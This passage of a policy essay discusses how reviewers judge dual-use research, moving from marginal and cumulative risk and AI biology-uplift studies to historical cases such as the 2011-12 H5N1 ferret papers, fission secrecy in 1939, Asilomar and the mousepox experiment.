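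Gronvall (2017), in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, points out that the knowledge, materials and technologies for such weapons are already accessible around the world. This is a reason to expect most single papers to add little, but a weaker reason to approve any particular paper without scrutiny, because journals select results for being new. An author who has presented a finding to the editor as a breakthrough can't easily argue to a security reviewer that it was already widely known.

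Races further weaken the defence that someone else would soon publish the result anyway. Suppose two laboratories are close to the same result, and each tells its board that the other will publish within a year. Both may be right, and both boards may approve the work for that reason. But if both laboratories had held back, nobody would have had the result. Because the defence holds for each laboratory alone but not for the two together, restraint may require an agreement between them.

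Some AI companies use similar reasoning in their safety policies. According to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a review by the AI policy research centre GovAI, these policies allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a model with similar capabilities and weaker safeguards. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, and the provision has some logic, since safeguards on the second model do little good if an attacker can use the first. But a third company may then use the second release to justify lowering its own safeguards.

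Each party's contribution to a risk also looks small when others are doing the same work. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes three AI developers, each independently 80 per cent likely to cause the same harm. The chance that at least one of them does so is 99.2 per cent. With one developer removed, it is still 96 per cent, so each adds only 3.2 percentage points. Each developer looks nearly harmless because the other two are present. The early papers in the four-step model look harmless for a different reason, which is that the other steps are missing. How to divide the blame is a separate moral question, but a regulator who adds up the three developers' contributions will put the total risk at 9.6 per cent when it is actually 99.2 per cent.

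### Choosing what to compare with

How much a result adds to a dangerous capability depends on the baseline, so the choice of baseline can decide how the result is judged. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that AI developers variously compare a new model with human performance, the world at some earlier date, their own previous model or a competitor's. If the baseline rises with every release, total risk may grow unnoticed, which Ziosi and colleagues describe as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

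A series of AI models can raise the same problem as the series of 156 small papers. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Against a post-AI baseline, every model in a series may look like a small and acceptable addition. Measuring from a fixed date has the same effect as the rule that counts everything since the start, but a developer may then have to restrict a model that gives attackers nothing they can't already get elsewhere.

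Older industries often avoid the problem by limiting total risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American aviation standard, under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. European transport uses a relative test, requiring new systems to be at least as safe as existing ones. Such a test is less worrying for trains than for publications because a new train often replaces an old one, while a new paper adds to the earlier ones.

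The difference is especially important for open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and keep. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that a company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but nobody can effectively recall one that people have downloaded. It calls judging each open release against the last one a "slippery slope". The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) is more favorable to such comparisons. It treats the net added risk as minimal when a release only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and it proposes lighter checks for models well behind the best closed ones. But it accepts that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm may follow, because users can later modify a model and weaken its protections. Others can likewise improve a published method after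 the board has finished reviewing it.

### Skill that papers do not carry

So far, we have assumed that a paper that solves a step raises a reader's chance of completing that step to 1. Claire Marris, Catherine Jefferson and Filippa Lentzos, social scientists at King's College London, reject that assumption in *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*. They emphasise *tacit knowledge*, the skill and know-how that people acquire by practising and working alongside others and can't readily write down. They cite an argument that people need some tacit knowledge even to use a bread machine that comes with instructions. The Corson panel made a related point about industrial know-how.

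Their second argument is that a weapons programme is hard to organise. It has to get through research, development, production and testing, and each stage needs teams of different experts who cooperate. Historical studies found that these requirements constrained even the state programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union and Iraq. Studies of would-be bioterrorists, including the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, also found serious practical difficulties. On this view, it is a mistake for reviewers to look for danger in single "pieces" of research, because one piece seldom gives anyone a capability.

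The argument makes most publications look less dangerous. If the model includes a fifth factor of 0.1 for skill and organisation, which no paper changes, every addition in the table becomes ten times smaller. The third paper now adds 0.009, so the board approves it and stops only the fourth. That decision is right if the fifth factor stays at 0.1. But if a later development removes the need for skill, the attacker's chance rises from one in 100 to one in ten, and the three papers are already in print.

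A central disagreement is whether the need for skill will last. Lewis and colleagues accept that tacit knowledge may be an important barrier to misuse, but they doubt it will remain one as science becomes more accessible. They believe security concerns are increasingly about biological information more than biological materials. They also advise reviewers to consider how hazardous a result will be in future, for example when a technique it depends on is about to become much cheaper. Some synthetic biologists explicitly aim to reduce the need for craft skill. Marris and colleagues reply that kits and online resources can replace only the weaker kinds of tacit knowledge, and that people still acquire the stronger kinds through trial and error or something like an apprenticeship.

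Marris and colleagues cite the anthrax letters of 2001, which were among the few actual bioterrorist attacks, to criticise policies that look for danger only among outsiders. The authorities attributed the letters to Bruce Ivins, a professional biologist working for the US Department of Defense. The case also complicates their own argument, because the need for tacit knowledge does not stop someone who already has it. A new paper could give such a person the one thing they lack.

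### Whether AI lowers the need for skill

AI models can help test the disagreement because they can answer questions and correct mistakes, as a colleague might. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete hands-on biology tasks without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with certain safety filters switched off. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

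Those figures represent only four people and five people, too few successes to rule out a substantial effect in either direction, so they support the tacit-knowledge argument less strongly than they seem to. In a post hoc analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages they tracked.

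Reviewers could correctly conclude from the same trial that the models made no difference, if they looked only at the completed sequence, or that the models probably helped, if they looked at the stages. A 1.4-fold gain at each of four independent steps would compound to almost fourfold, but the trial's pooled estimate for the whole core sequence was only about 1.3. The steps may not have been independent, since the same few capable people could have accounted for much of the success at every task.

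The effect was much clearer on computers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The contrast with the laboratory suggests that hands-on work was the obstacle. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT suggesting that AI also helps professional scientists less with lab experiments than with other work.

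In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later study for the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the trial participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given wrong advice, so some participants who seemed to lack manual skill had been following a bad plan. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that hands-on skill was not the only barrier and that a new trial could find a larger effect. Nobody can tell from the old transcripts how much larger it would be, because a participant with a good plan might still have failed at the lab work.

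Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge may create a false sense of security. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that several companies strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

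Lack of skill was an obstacle for novices in 2025, but part of what looked like lack of skill was bad advice, and advice is improving quickly. A reviewer can still count the need for skill as a reason to approve a paper today, but it is a poor reason to assume that the paper will be as harmless in ten years.

### Why reviews so rarely find anything

Reviews seldom find a single result worth stopping, as we would expect if single results usually add little. Rappert (2014) collected the figures in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* Of 16,000 manuscripts submitted to the journals of the American Society for Microbiology, three went to additional security review. Between 2005 and 2008, the Nature Publishing Group received 74,000 biology submissions, identified 28 as having dual-use potential and rejected none of them for that reason. In early 2012, the National Institutes of Health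 counted 785 projects involving especially dangerous pathogens or toxins and designated ten of them as dual use research of concern. As far as Rappert could tell, no formal civilian review since 2003 had found that the risks outweighed the benefits.

The obvious explanation is that very little research is dangerous, and scientists tend to agree. In the Swiss workshops that *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes, most participants rated the risk of misuse as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats, and only one reported being involved in a case of suspected misuse.

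Rappert, a sociologist at the University of Exeter, thinks the way reviewers work makes them less likely to worry about any one result. They take one proposal or manuscript at a time and try to separate what it adds from what was already known. Science is cumulative, so somebody can nearly always point to earlier work that suggested the same thing. Reviewers also tend to see the newest and most sophisticated research, which worries them less because few other groups could repeat it. They seldom consider what is becoming widely accessible.

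Reviewers usually assume that research will bring benefits, however distant, but they expect someone to demonstrate the risks. That means estimating whether unknown people will use a finding, at an unknown time, towards a capability that nobody has specified. Few scientists have the training or information to do this, and the official frameworks gave them no method. Imperiale and Casadevall, founding members of the NSABB who served for nine years, reach a similar judgement in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* (2018). They consider the phrase "reasonably anticipated" too subjective for most scientists, reviewers and editors to apply.

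Many systems also depend on researchers to notice the danger in their own work. Surveys have found that few are aware of it, and researchers have an obvious interest in finding none. Formal reviews seem to miss some of researchers' private worries. In a 2007 survey that Rappert cites, nearly one in six American life scientists said they had changed their research in some way because of concerns about bioterrorism. Only 16 per cent of those approached completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be much lower.

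The low counts are consistent with both explanations. A review system would find almost nothing if almost nothing were dangerous, or if a danger were building up through many papers, each adding too little to notice, as with the 156 that the imaginary board approved. To tell the two apart, someone would have to look at a whole series of papers together.

Rappert suggests assessing lines of research as well as single experiments. The 2005 papers that reported the sequencing and reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus followed a long series of funded and published studies, so reviewers could have examined the direction of the work years before the final manuscripts reached a journal. This power would not be entirely new, since funders with limited money already choose some lines of research over others. But assessing a whole line requires much more foresight. Before the first of the four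 papers, a board doing so would consider an addition of 0.9999 instead of 0.0009, and three of the papers in its calculation would not yet exist.

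## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011, American reviewers judged two real manuscripts that seemed very close to a capability people already feared, a flu virus as deadly as bird flu that also spread easily between people. The invented series of four papers, by contrast, began a long way from the weapon. The reviewers advised against publishing the two manuscripts in full, but voted in favour of it about three months later.

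The virus was H5N1, a bird flu strain that began infecting people in China in 1997. People rarely catch it, and those who do nearly always get it from poultry. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The true death rate may be lower than these counts imply, because doctors can easily miss mild cases. Nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread between people. The answer would help governments decide whether to spend money on preparing for an H5N1 pandemic or on other threats.

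Two groups doing NIH-funded research on bird flu each produced an altered virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and sent his paper to *Science*. Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

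These results were still intermediate, since nobody had shown that either virus would spread between people or how ill it would make them. But they were much closer to the feared capability than the yeast method or the bond, and an escape from the laboratory might have been enough to cause harm.

### The advice to withhold details

The government asked the NSABB, its biosecurity advisory board, to review both manuscripts. On 20 December 2011, NIH announced that the board had advised the journals to print the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. Neither the board nor the government could force the journals to comply. The health department passed on the advice and promised to find a secure way to give the missing details to scientists who needed them. The board had never before advised against publishing information from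 a research paper, as President Obama's science adviser later confirmed.

The board's members explained their reasons in *Science* on 31 January 2012, in an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They asked whether malevolent people could use the knowledge to build a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They unanimously judged that the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude" and outweighed the benefits of full publication.

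The members judged the research by its eventual capability. The two viruses in question spread between ferrets, but the members based their decision mainly on a virus that might spread between people. They did not want to suppress the finding altogether, because they thought it very important to know that H5N1 could adapt to mammals. Governments could prepare for a natural pandemic without knowing how the laboratories had altered the virus.

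Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu scientists had already announced a voluntary 60-day pause on 20 January. It covered experiments to make bird flu viruses more transmissible in mammals and experiments with the viruses that already spread between ferrets. NIH and other American agencies agreed to observe the pause, which eventually lasted about a year. It gave everyone time to talk but could not affect the two manuscripts, which were already finished.

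### The meeting in Geneva

On 16 and 17 February, the WHO brought together 22 people who had worked on the research, had overseen it or knew about it, including representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted papers under tight security. They agreed that redaction was "not viable" for these two papers and preferred to see them published in full, once the WHO and others had explained the work to the public and reviewed its safety. They also wanted the pause to continue until the authorities had settled the safety conditions for further work.

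The participants' objections to redaction were mostly practical. Someone would have to decide which of the world's laboratories could see the details, send them out securely and make sure that nobody passed them on. No such system existed, and the participants did not think anyone could build one quickly. The methods were also not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out whatever the journals removed.

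Michael Tu, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, adds that many scientists outside the two laboratories already knew the methods and results. He also asks whether restricting access to people with a legitimate need would have stopped Bruce Ivins, the government anthrax researcher whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 letter attacks. It probably wouldn't have, since Ivins had a good professional reason to see such work.

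Redaction might still have kept the details from less skilled people, who could not have filled the gaps themselves. How much that would have improved safety depends on the dispute about tacit knowledge, because those people were the least likely to succeed even with the full paper.

The meeting also had to consider a 2011 WHO agreement under which countries that supply samples of potentially pandemic flu viruses receive a share of the benefits of research on them. If the United States withheld the results, some of those countries might stop sending samples, and health officials everywhere would know less about how the virus was changing.

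The participants were well placed to judge whether redaction would work. Their agreement is weaker evidence about whether the benefits outweighed the danger, because the WHO had chosen people close to the research and asked them to leave the wider social and scientific questions for another meeting.

### The second review

The health department asked the board to reconsider, and Kawaoka and Fouchier revised their manuscripts. On 29 and 30 March 2012, the board voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after further scientific clarification.

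The members had new information about the danger. MDedge reported that Fouchier had told an open meeting in February that his virus was less transmissible and less harmful than early press reports had suggested. After reading the revised papers, the majority concluded that neither described a virus that appeared to be both highly pathogenic and able to spread through the air between ferrets. The members also heard a classified security briefing.

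Unpublished data on how H5N1 was evolving in nature also persuaded the board's majority that the details could help health officials monitor the virus. They now worried that withholding the details would damage international cooperation. The Congressional Research Service points out that the board never stated how much weight each factor carried, so outsiders can't tell whether the clarifications alone would have reversed the advice.

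The test had also changed since the winter, when the members had asked mainly how terrible a pandemic might be. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board supports unrestricted publication unless someone could directly misuse the information to create a significant and near-term risk, or unless the risks are so great that no benefit could justify them. In March, the majority relied on the first exception and found that the data were "not immediately enabling". They were asking what someone could soon do with these two papers, which is much closer to judging research by its intermediate steps.

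The vote split because members disagreed about the properties of the virus, not because the test had changed. The six dissenters also asked whether Fouchier's data were immediately enabling, and they thought the data were. They read the revised paper as showing that the altered virus spread between ferrets through the air and appeared to be as pathogenic as the strain it came from. They found Kawaoka's paper less worrying because he had used less virulent strains.

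The majority also continued to consider the eventual capability. They judged that Fouchier's paper would not enable someone to make a virus with both dangerous properties, and they specified that it should not include any further information that would.

Board member Michael Osterholm objected to this reasoning. In a 12 April letter quoted by Domestic Preparedness, he called the March meeting "one-sided" and worried about the precedent. He expected more work from Fouchier's group and feared that the next paper could be "the straw that breaks the camel's back". The four-paper model has the same problem. NIH replied to his complaints about the meeting, but choosing the speakers more fairly would not have solved that problem.

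### Ferrets, people and surveillance

Flu in ferrets resembles human flu in some respects, but supporters of publication often stressed that a virus that spreads between caged ferrets might spread poorly between humans or make them less ill. The WHO participants noted that neither study had been designed to measure how transmissible or harmful the new viruses were.

But this argument also implies smaller benefits. If the ferret results are a poor guide to what would infect people, they are also a poor guide to which wild viruses health officials should worry about. One can still defend both claims, because officials can use an unreliable clue. If they investigate a suspicious virus and find it harmless, they have lost some time, whereas an attacker needs the altered virus to work in people.

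The two sides also disagreed about what surveillance could achieve. The WHO participants expected the results to help with detecting dangerous strains early and perhaps with vaccines. The board's dissenters replied that wild viruses might evolve in other ways, so watching for the changes found in the laboratory could distract people from more important ones. They added that existing surveillance was too weak to catch a highly transmissible strain before it spread. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for dangerous traits than for particular genetic changes, which somewhat weakens the case for publishing every detail.

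People who took the natural threat equally seriously could disagree about publication. Inglesby (2012), testifying before a Senate committee on 26 April, was convinced that H5N1 was a serious danger but opposed publication. For someone with that view, the same danger that makes preparation urgent also makes it alarming to publish a method of bringing the virus closer to humans.

### Publication and the Dutch export licence

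The health department accepted the board's new advice on 20 April, and *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May. The journal's editors had commissioned their own assessment, which also favoured full publication. That year they adopted a general policy against redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. According to the National Academies, the journal sought technical assessments of six papers with dual-use concerns in 2015 and 2016 and rejected none because of the risk.

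Fouchier had to wait longer because the Dutch government regarded sending his paper to an American journal as an export. European rules require a licence to export certain goods and knowledge that could help someone make weapons, but they exempt fundamental research. Fouchier claimed the exemption, but at other times he had described the work as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which made it sound more applied. If he had published without a licence, he could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

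He first said he would ignore the requirement, then applied under protest. On 23 April, thirty experts discussed the risks and benefits at the foreign ministry in The Hague. The responsible minister described the meeting to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken, Landbouw en Innovatie* (2012). The government granted the licence on 27 April, and *Science* published the paper on 22 June.

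The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the requirement in court. In September 2013 a district court ruled that the government had been right to demand a licence. In mid-2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling, reasoning that the centre had no case because it already had its licence. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the appeal court never decided whether the research was fundamental or whether the government was entitled to ask for a licence.

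The export licence was a poor way to judge the research. *Gain-of-Function Debate* (Van der Bruggen, 2015) describes it as the only instrument the government believed it had. The requirement depended on whether the knowledge left the country and whether the work counted as fundamental. The European Society for Virology (2015) noted that nobody knew whether Fouchier would have needed permission to publish in a European journal, although people all over the world could have read that journal too.

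### Why the board had approved the 1918 virus

The board had faced a similar choice in 2005 over the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Some scientists considered it irresponsible to bring the virus back, but the board unanimously recommended full publication because it thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

Neither way of judging easily explains why the board was more cautious in 2011. The 1918 virus had already caused a human pandemic, so it could clearly spread between people. A reviewer who judged by capability had at least as much reason to worry about it as about a virus that spread between ferrets, and one who judged by steps would have noticed that the laboratory had produced a live virus known to be deadly.

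One possible explanation is that people have some immunity to the 1918 virus, having lived with its descendants for most of the past century, whereas hardly anyone has had H5N1. In their 2012 article, the board's members emphasised that new diseases had been especially deadly in populations without immunity. H5N1 also kills a much larger share of the people known to have caught it. These differences could justify different advice, but only if the board believed that an altered H5N1 would stay so lethal while spreading between people, and the ferret experiments left that uncertain.

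### The funding pause and the years since

The voluntary pause ended in January 2013, and the argument resumed in 2014. By then, people worried more about accidents, which Imperiale and Casadevall attribute partly to the absence of new bioterrorist attacks. That summer, American officials disclosed that federal laboratories had accidentally shipped live anthrax and a dangerous flu strain, and had found forgotten samples of smallpox. New papers describing altered flu viruses appeared at about the same time.

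In October, the government paused new federal grants for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS while the board prepared new recommendations. It lifted the pause in December 2017 and issued guidance on funding such work. The pause did not apply to other countries or to privately funded research.

A pause on grants acts much earlier than a request to a journal, because it can stop an experiment before there is a virus to escape or a result to publish. But it also stops useful work. Imperiale and Casadevall cite surveys suggesting that young scientists may avoid the field because of the continuing controversy, although it's hard to separate the effect of the pause from that of the wider dispute.

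Scientists disagreed about the risk of accidents as well as misuse, even though they can inspect laboratories. Imperiale and Casadevall report that by some calculations a serious accident was likely in the near future, while others put the probability near zero. The two sides still had no agreed estimate after a three-year pause in funding.

There is no public record of anyone using either bird flu paper to cause harm, or of an outbreak from either virus. That is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that publication was safe. Suppose publication had created a one per cent chance of catastrophe each year, which almost anyone would consider unacceptable. The chance of getting through the first fourteen years without a catastrophe would still have been about 87 per cent, not much lower than the roughly 99 per cent chance if the annual risk were one in 1,000.

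The benefits are just as difficult to measure. Supporters say such experiments help officials assess viruses found in animals, but even a correct warning does little good unless governments act on it and manufacturers can produce enough vaccine. If a warning did prevent an outbreak, it would be hard to show that officials would have missed the danger without these papers. No one can observe what would have happened if the journals had printed redacted versions. Hindsight might have settled the matter if investigators had traced a disaster to the papers, but it can't without one.

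### Too late for most options

When the board received the manuscripts, the viruses already existed, Fouchier had spoken about his in public, and other scientists knew how the groups had made them. Classifying the research was impractical because the groups had done all the work in the open. The only remaining option was voluntary redaction, which nobody knew how to administer. Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University who wanted all such research to stop, called publication controls "utterly futile". Many of the people who wanted the papers published agreed with him on this point.

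A funder has more choices before an experiment begins. It can refuse funding, ask for a safer design, require a more secure laboratory or agree with the researchers in advance on how they will report the results. Kawaoka's decision to use less virulent strains seems to have made his paper more acceptable than any later editing could have. The board concluded in March 2012 that reviewers should deal with dual-use concerns early in the research, and the National Academies found in 2017 that intervening early was likely to be more effective than intervening at publication.

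There had been an earlier opportunity to consider the risks. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who helped develop a biosecurity code of conduct for scientists, told Arms Control Law that the case arguably began four or five years before the Malta conference, when Fouchier obtained NIH money to investigate whether H5N1 could become transmissible through the air. The researchers followed the safety rules, and Fouchier had even served on the advisory board for the Dutch code. Yet according to the Congressional Research Service, NIH did not recognise the dual-use nature of the results until the groups submitted their manuscripts. The project's purpose alone should have prompted someone to ask what would happen if it succeeded.

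This doesn't mean that NIH should have refused to fund the work. If it had, these projects would not have shown that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, which even the board members who wanted to withhold the details thought the world needed to know. Early reviewers can also be wrong about what an experiment will produce. According to van der Bruggen, even Fouchier's team was surprised when its experiment succeeded.

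Van der Bruggen and his colleagues at the Dutch academy of sciences therefore recommended assessing such work at the funding stage and continuing to monitor it as results came in or political circumstances changed. They wanted a permanent, independent committee that scientists could consult. The Dutch government declined to create one in October 2014 because it believed its export-control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise.

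A committee of this kind could have discussed the H5N1 project while there was still time to change it. But with no virus or manuscript to examine, it would have had to rely largely on a forecast of what the research might make possible.

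## How well eventual capabilities have been foreseen

A committee that reviews research before it starts has to rely on a forecast, and forecasts tend to be least accurate early on, when they would be most useful. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what its effects will be. By the time they know, industries, armies and careers depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

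Reviewers who judge research by its eventual capabilities act early, with little evidence. Judging by intermediate steps means waiting for better evidence, at the risk of acting too late. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, but this helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. The dilemma is more serious when early forecasts are poor, and their accuracy has varied a great deal.

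### Fission in 1939 and 1940

*Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the physics historian Spencer Weart, describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began to worry about nuclear weapons before anyone had discovered nuclear fission. From 1933 he looked for an element that could sustain a chain reaction, in which each nucleus that breaks up releases particles that break up others. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering then.

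In January 1939 Szilard learned that scientists had split the uranium nucleus. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons each split released, which nobody had measured. Szilard and Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, both wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

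On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was likely to try the same measurement. In the letter, which is included in the letters and cables of Joliot and Szilard, he warned of bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general" and more so in the hands of certain governments. He told Joliot that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject, and promised to cable if they decided anything. He also hoped that uranium would release too few neutrons to matter.

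By mid-March both groups had detected neutrons, and Joliot's group had published. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to a journal the day after German troops invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia, but they then agreed to delay printing. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would submit papers as usual, to establish who had made each discovery, but journals would not print them until it was certain that printing them would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a laboratory in Washington agreed to withhold future papers.

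Joliot answered that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. He then said he would publish. On 22 April *Nature* printed his group's estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. According to Weart, it prompted scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, to approach their governments, and official research programmes followed.

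In a letter of 19 April, Joliot told Szilard that he had been among the first to understand the reasons for secrecy, but that others were working on the question and newspapers and journals had already explained what fission might lead to. He accepted an agreement in principle, provided it covered every laboratory likely to take up the subject. His colleagues later recalled other motives, including a belief in open science and a fear of losing credit and funding to rivals.

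The French group overestimated the competition. Fermi had written to Joliot that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was trying to understand fission, but Weart finds that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment on neutrons. If Paris and Columbia had both withheld their findings, the result might have stayed private for some time, though it is hard to say how long because the discovery of fission was already public and German physicists understood its importance.

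Szilard correctly foresaw that an atomic bomb could be built. Joliot's group, Fermi and the Danish physicist Niels Bohr all doubted that anyone would build one soon, if ever. They were right about the only kind of bomb that anyone had seriously considered, which would have needed tons of natural uranium, but they treated that design as the only option. The United States built other kinds of bomb and used them six years later.

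Restraint worked better in 1940, when more physicists were frightened. Szilard withheld one of his own papers, and Fermi reluctantly kept back a measurement that mattered for building reactors. German scientists later got the same measurement wrong, which sent their reactor work in a less practical direction. In June two physicists at Berkeley published a revealing result because they had not noticed its connection with fission. Colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, then persuaded journal editors, without any government involvement, to send him fission papers before printing them. His committee released the harmless ones and circulated the rest privately, and he expected to publish those later with their original dates.

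Reviewers who judged each of these results by itself would have approved them all, since counting neutrons is harmless. Judging by the capability did better, at least for people who wanted to keep the bomb from Germany. But a correct forecast wasn't enough in 1939, because the people who had to act on it didn't believe it or didn't trust one another to comply. The Corson panel's test of how soon a finding will have applications would also have failed, because most experts a government might have consulted in the spring of 1939 would have said a bomb was many years away.

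### Recombinant DNA and the Asilomar conference

In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack heard that Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford planned to take DNA from a virus that causes cancer in hamster cells and put it into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Pollack and Cobb (2022), in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?*, recall his fear that the experiment might cause cancer in people. Berg took the objection seriously. In July 1974 he and other American scientists called for a voluntary pause in some work on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and scientists everywhere observed the pause.

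About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether paused work on recombinant DNA could resume. They had little evidence about the risks, and the conference's summary statement gave "this ignorance" as the reason for caution. The participants agreed that most experiments should go ahead under four levels of risk, with stricter containment at each higher level. They deferred a few experiments that seemed too dangerous for any laboratory then available. They called the levels interim and expected to revise them "upward or downward" with experience. They also recognised that many hazards might turn out to be less serious or less likely than they suspected.

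Some people thought the statement was too cautious, while others wanted it to be more cautious. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that only four or five participants voted against it. They included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, and Stanley Cohen, who objected to approving a text he had not seen in writing. The next day, an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories.

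The accidents feared from recombinant DNA research did not happen. In *The recombinant DNA controversy*, Berg and Singer (1995) report that millions of experiments over twenty years had produced no documented hazard to public health. They conclude that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right. Both had helped organise the Asilomar conference, so they were also rejecting their own earlier fears. Scientists at the time expected useful products sooner than they came, and very few participants foresaw how far the methods would change biology and other fields.

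The early containment may have prevented some accidents, so the clean record does not show that every precaution was unnecessary. But the harm also did not appear after the authorities relaxed the rules, and biologists found that species exchange DNA in nature, which weakened one of the original fears. The record is weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, which the conference statement does not discuss.

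Fredrickson, who directed NIH during much of the controversy, argues against judging the conference by what happened afterwards, whether that is the absence of the feared hazards or the knowledge the methods produced. This is fair to the participants, who could only act on what they knew, but testing their forecasts requires comparing them with what happened.

At Asilomar, scientists mostly judged research by its intermediate steps, asking what each class of experiment might release and how well a laboratory could contain it. If they had judged the whole field by the worst outcome anyone imagined, such as a new infectious cancer, they might have delayed the hormones, vaccines and diagnostic tests that followed. The provisional rules still burdened research, since NIH didn't substantially relax them until the end of 1978. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies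 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines included a procedure for amending them as researchers gained experience.

Some regulators did not relax their rules as the evidence improved. Berg and Singer complained in 1995 that plants with precise, known genetic changes still faced stricter requirements than traditionally bred plants, whose genetic changes were likely to be unknown. A rule that officials can easily reverse in principle may last for decades if nobody has a strong reason to revisit it.

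### The mouse virus of 2001

The Australian mousepox project aimed to control mice. A reviewer who examined only that aim would have seen a possible benefit to farmers and no hint that the result would raise fears about smallpox.

Lewis and colleagues report that another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that the researchers should not have attempted the experiment. That group was commenting afterwards, when a result looks easier to predict. Still, the disagreement suggests that a review might have caught the problem, especially if reviewers had asked specialists what the modification might do to the virus instead of asking only what the project was for.

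Once the researchers had the result, people could consider the capability directly, but they still disagreed about whether to publish it. The Australian government thought publishing was safer, partly because another team might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could produce. Some experts believed the paper helped by showing that vaccines alone might not be enough against smallpox and by encouraging work on drugs. Others thought it could only endanger people. There is no public record of anyone using the finding to make a more dangerous smallpox virus, but as with the bird flu papers, that doesn't prove publication was safe.

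Neither way of judging the project would have worked reliably at the start. Reviewers would have approved it if they had looked only at its intermediate steps, and they could have judged its eventual capability only if someone had thought of it. In a second review, when the result arrived, they could have considered smallpox before the researchers told anyone else. The American policy of 2026 similarly requires researchers to stop and report unexpected results, but only in research that it covers.

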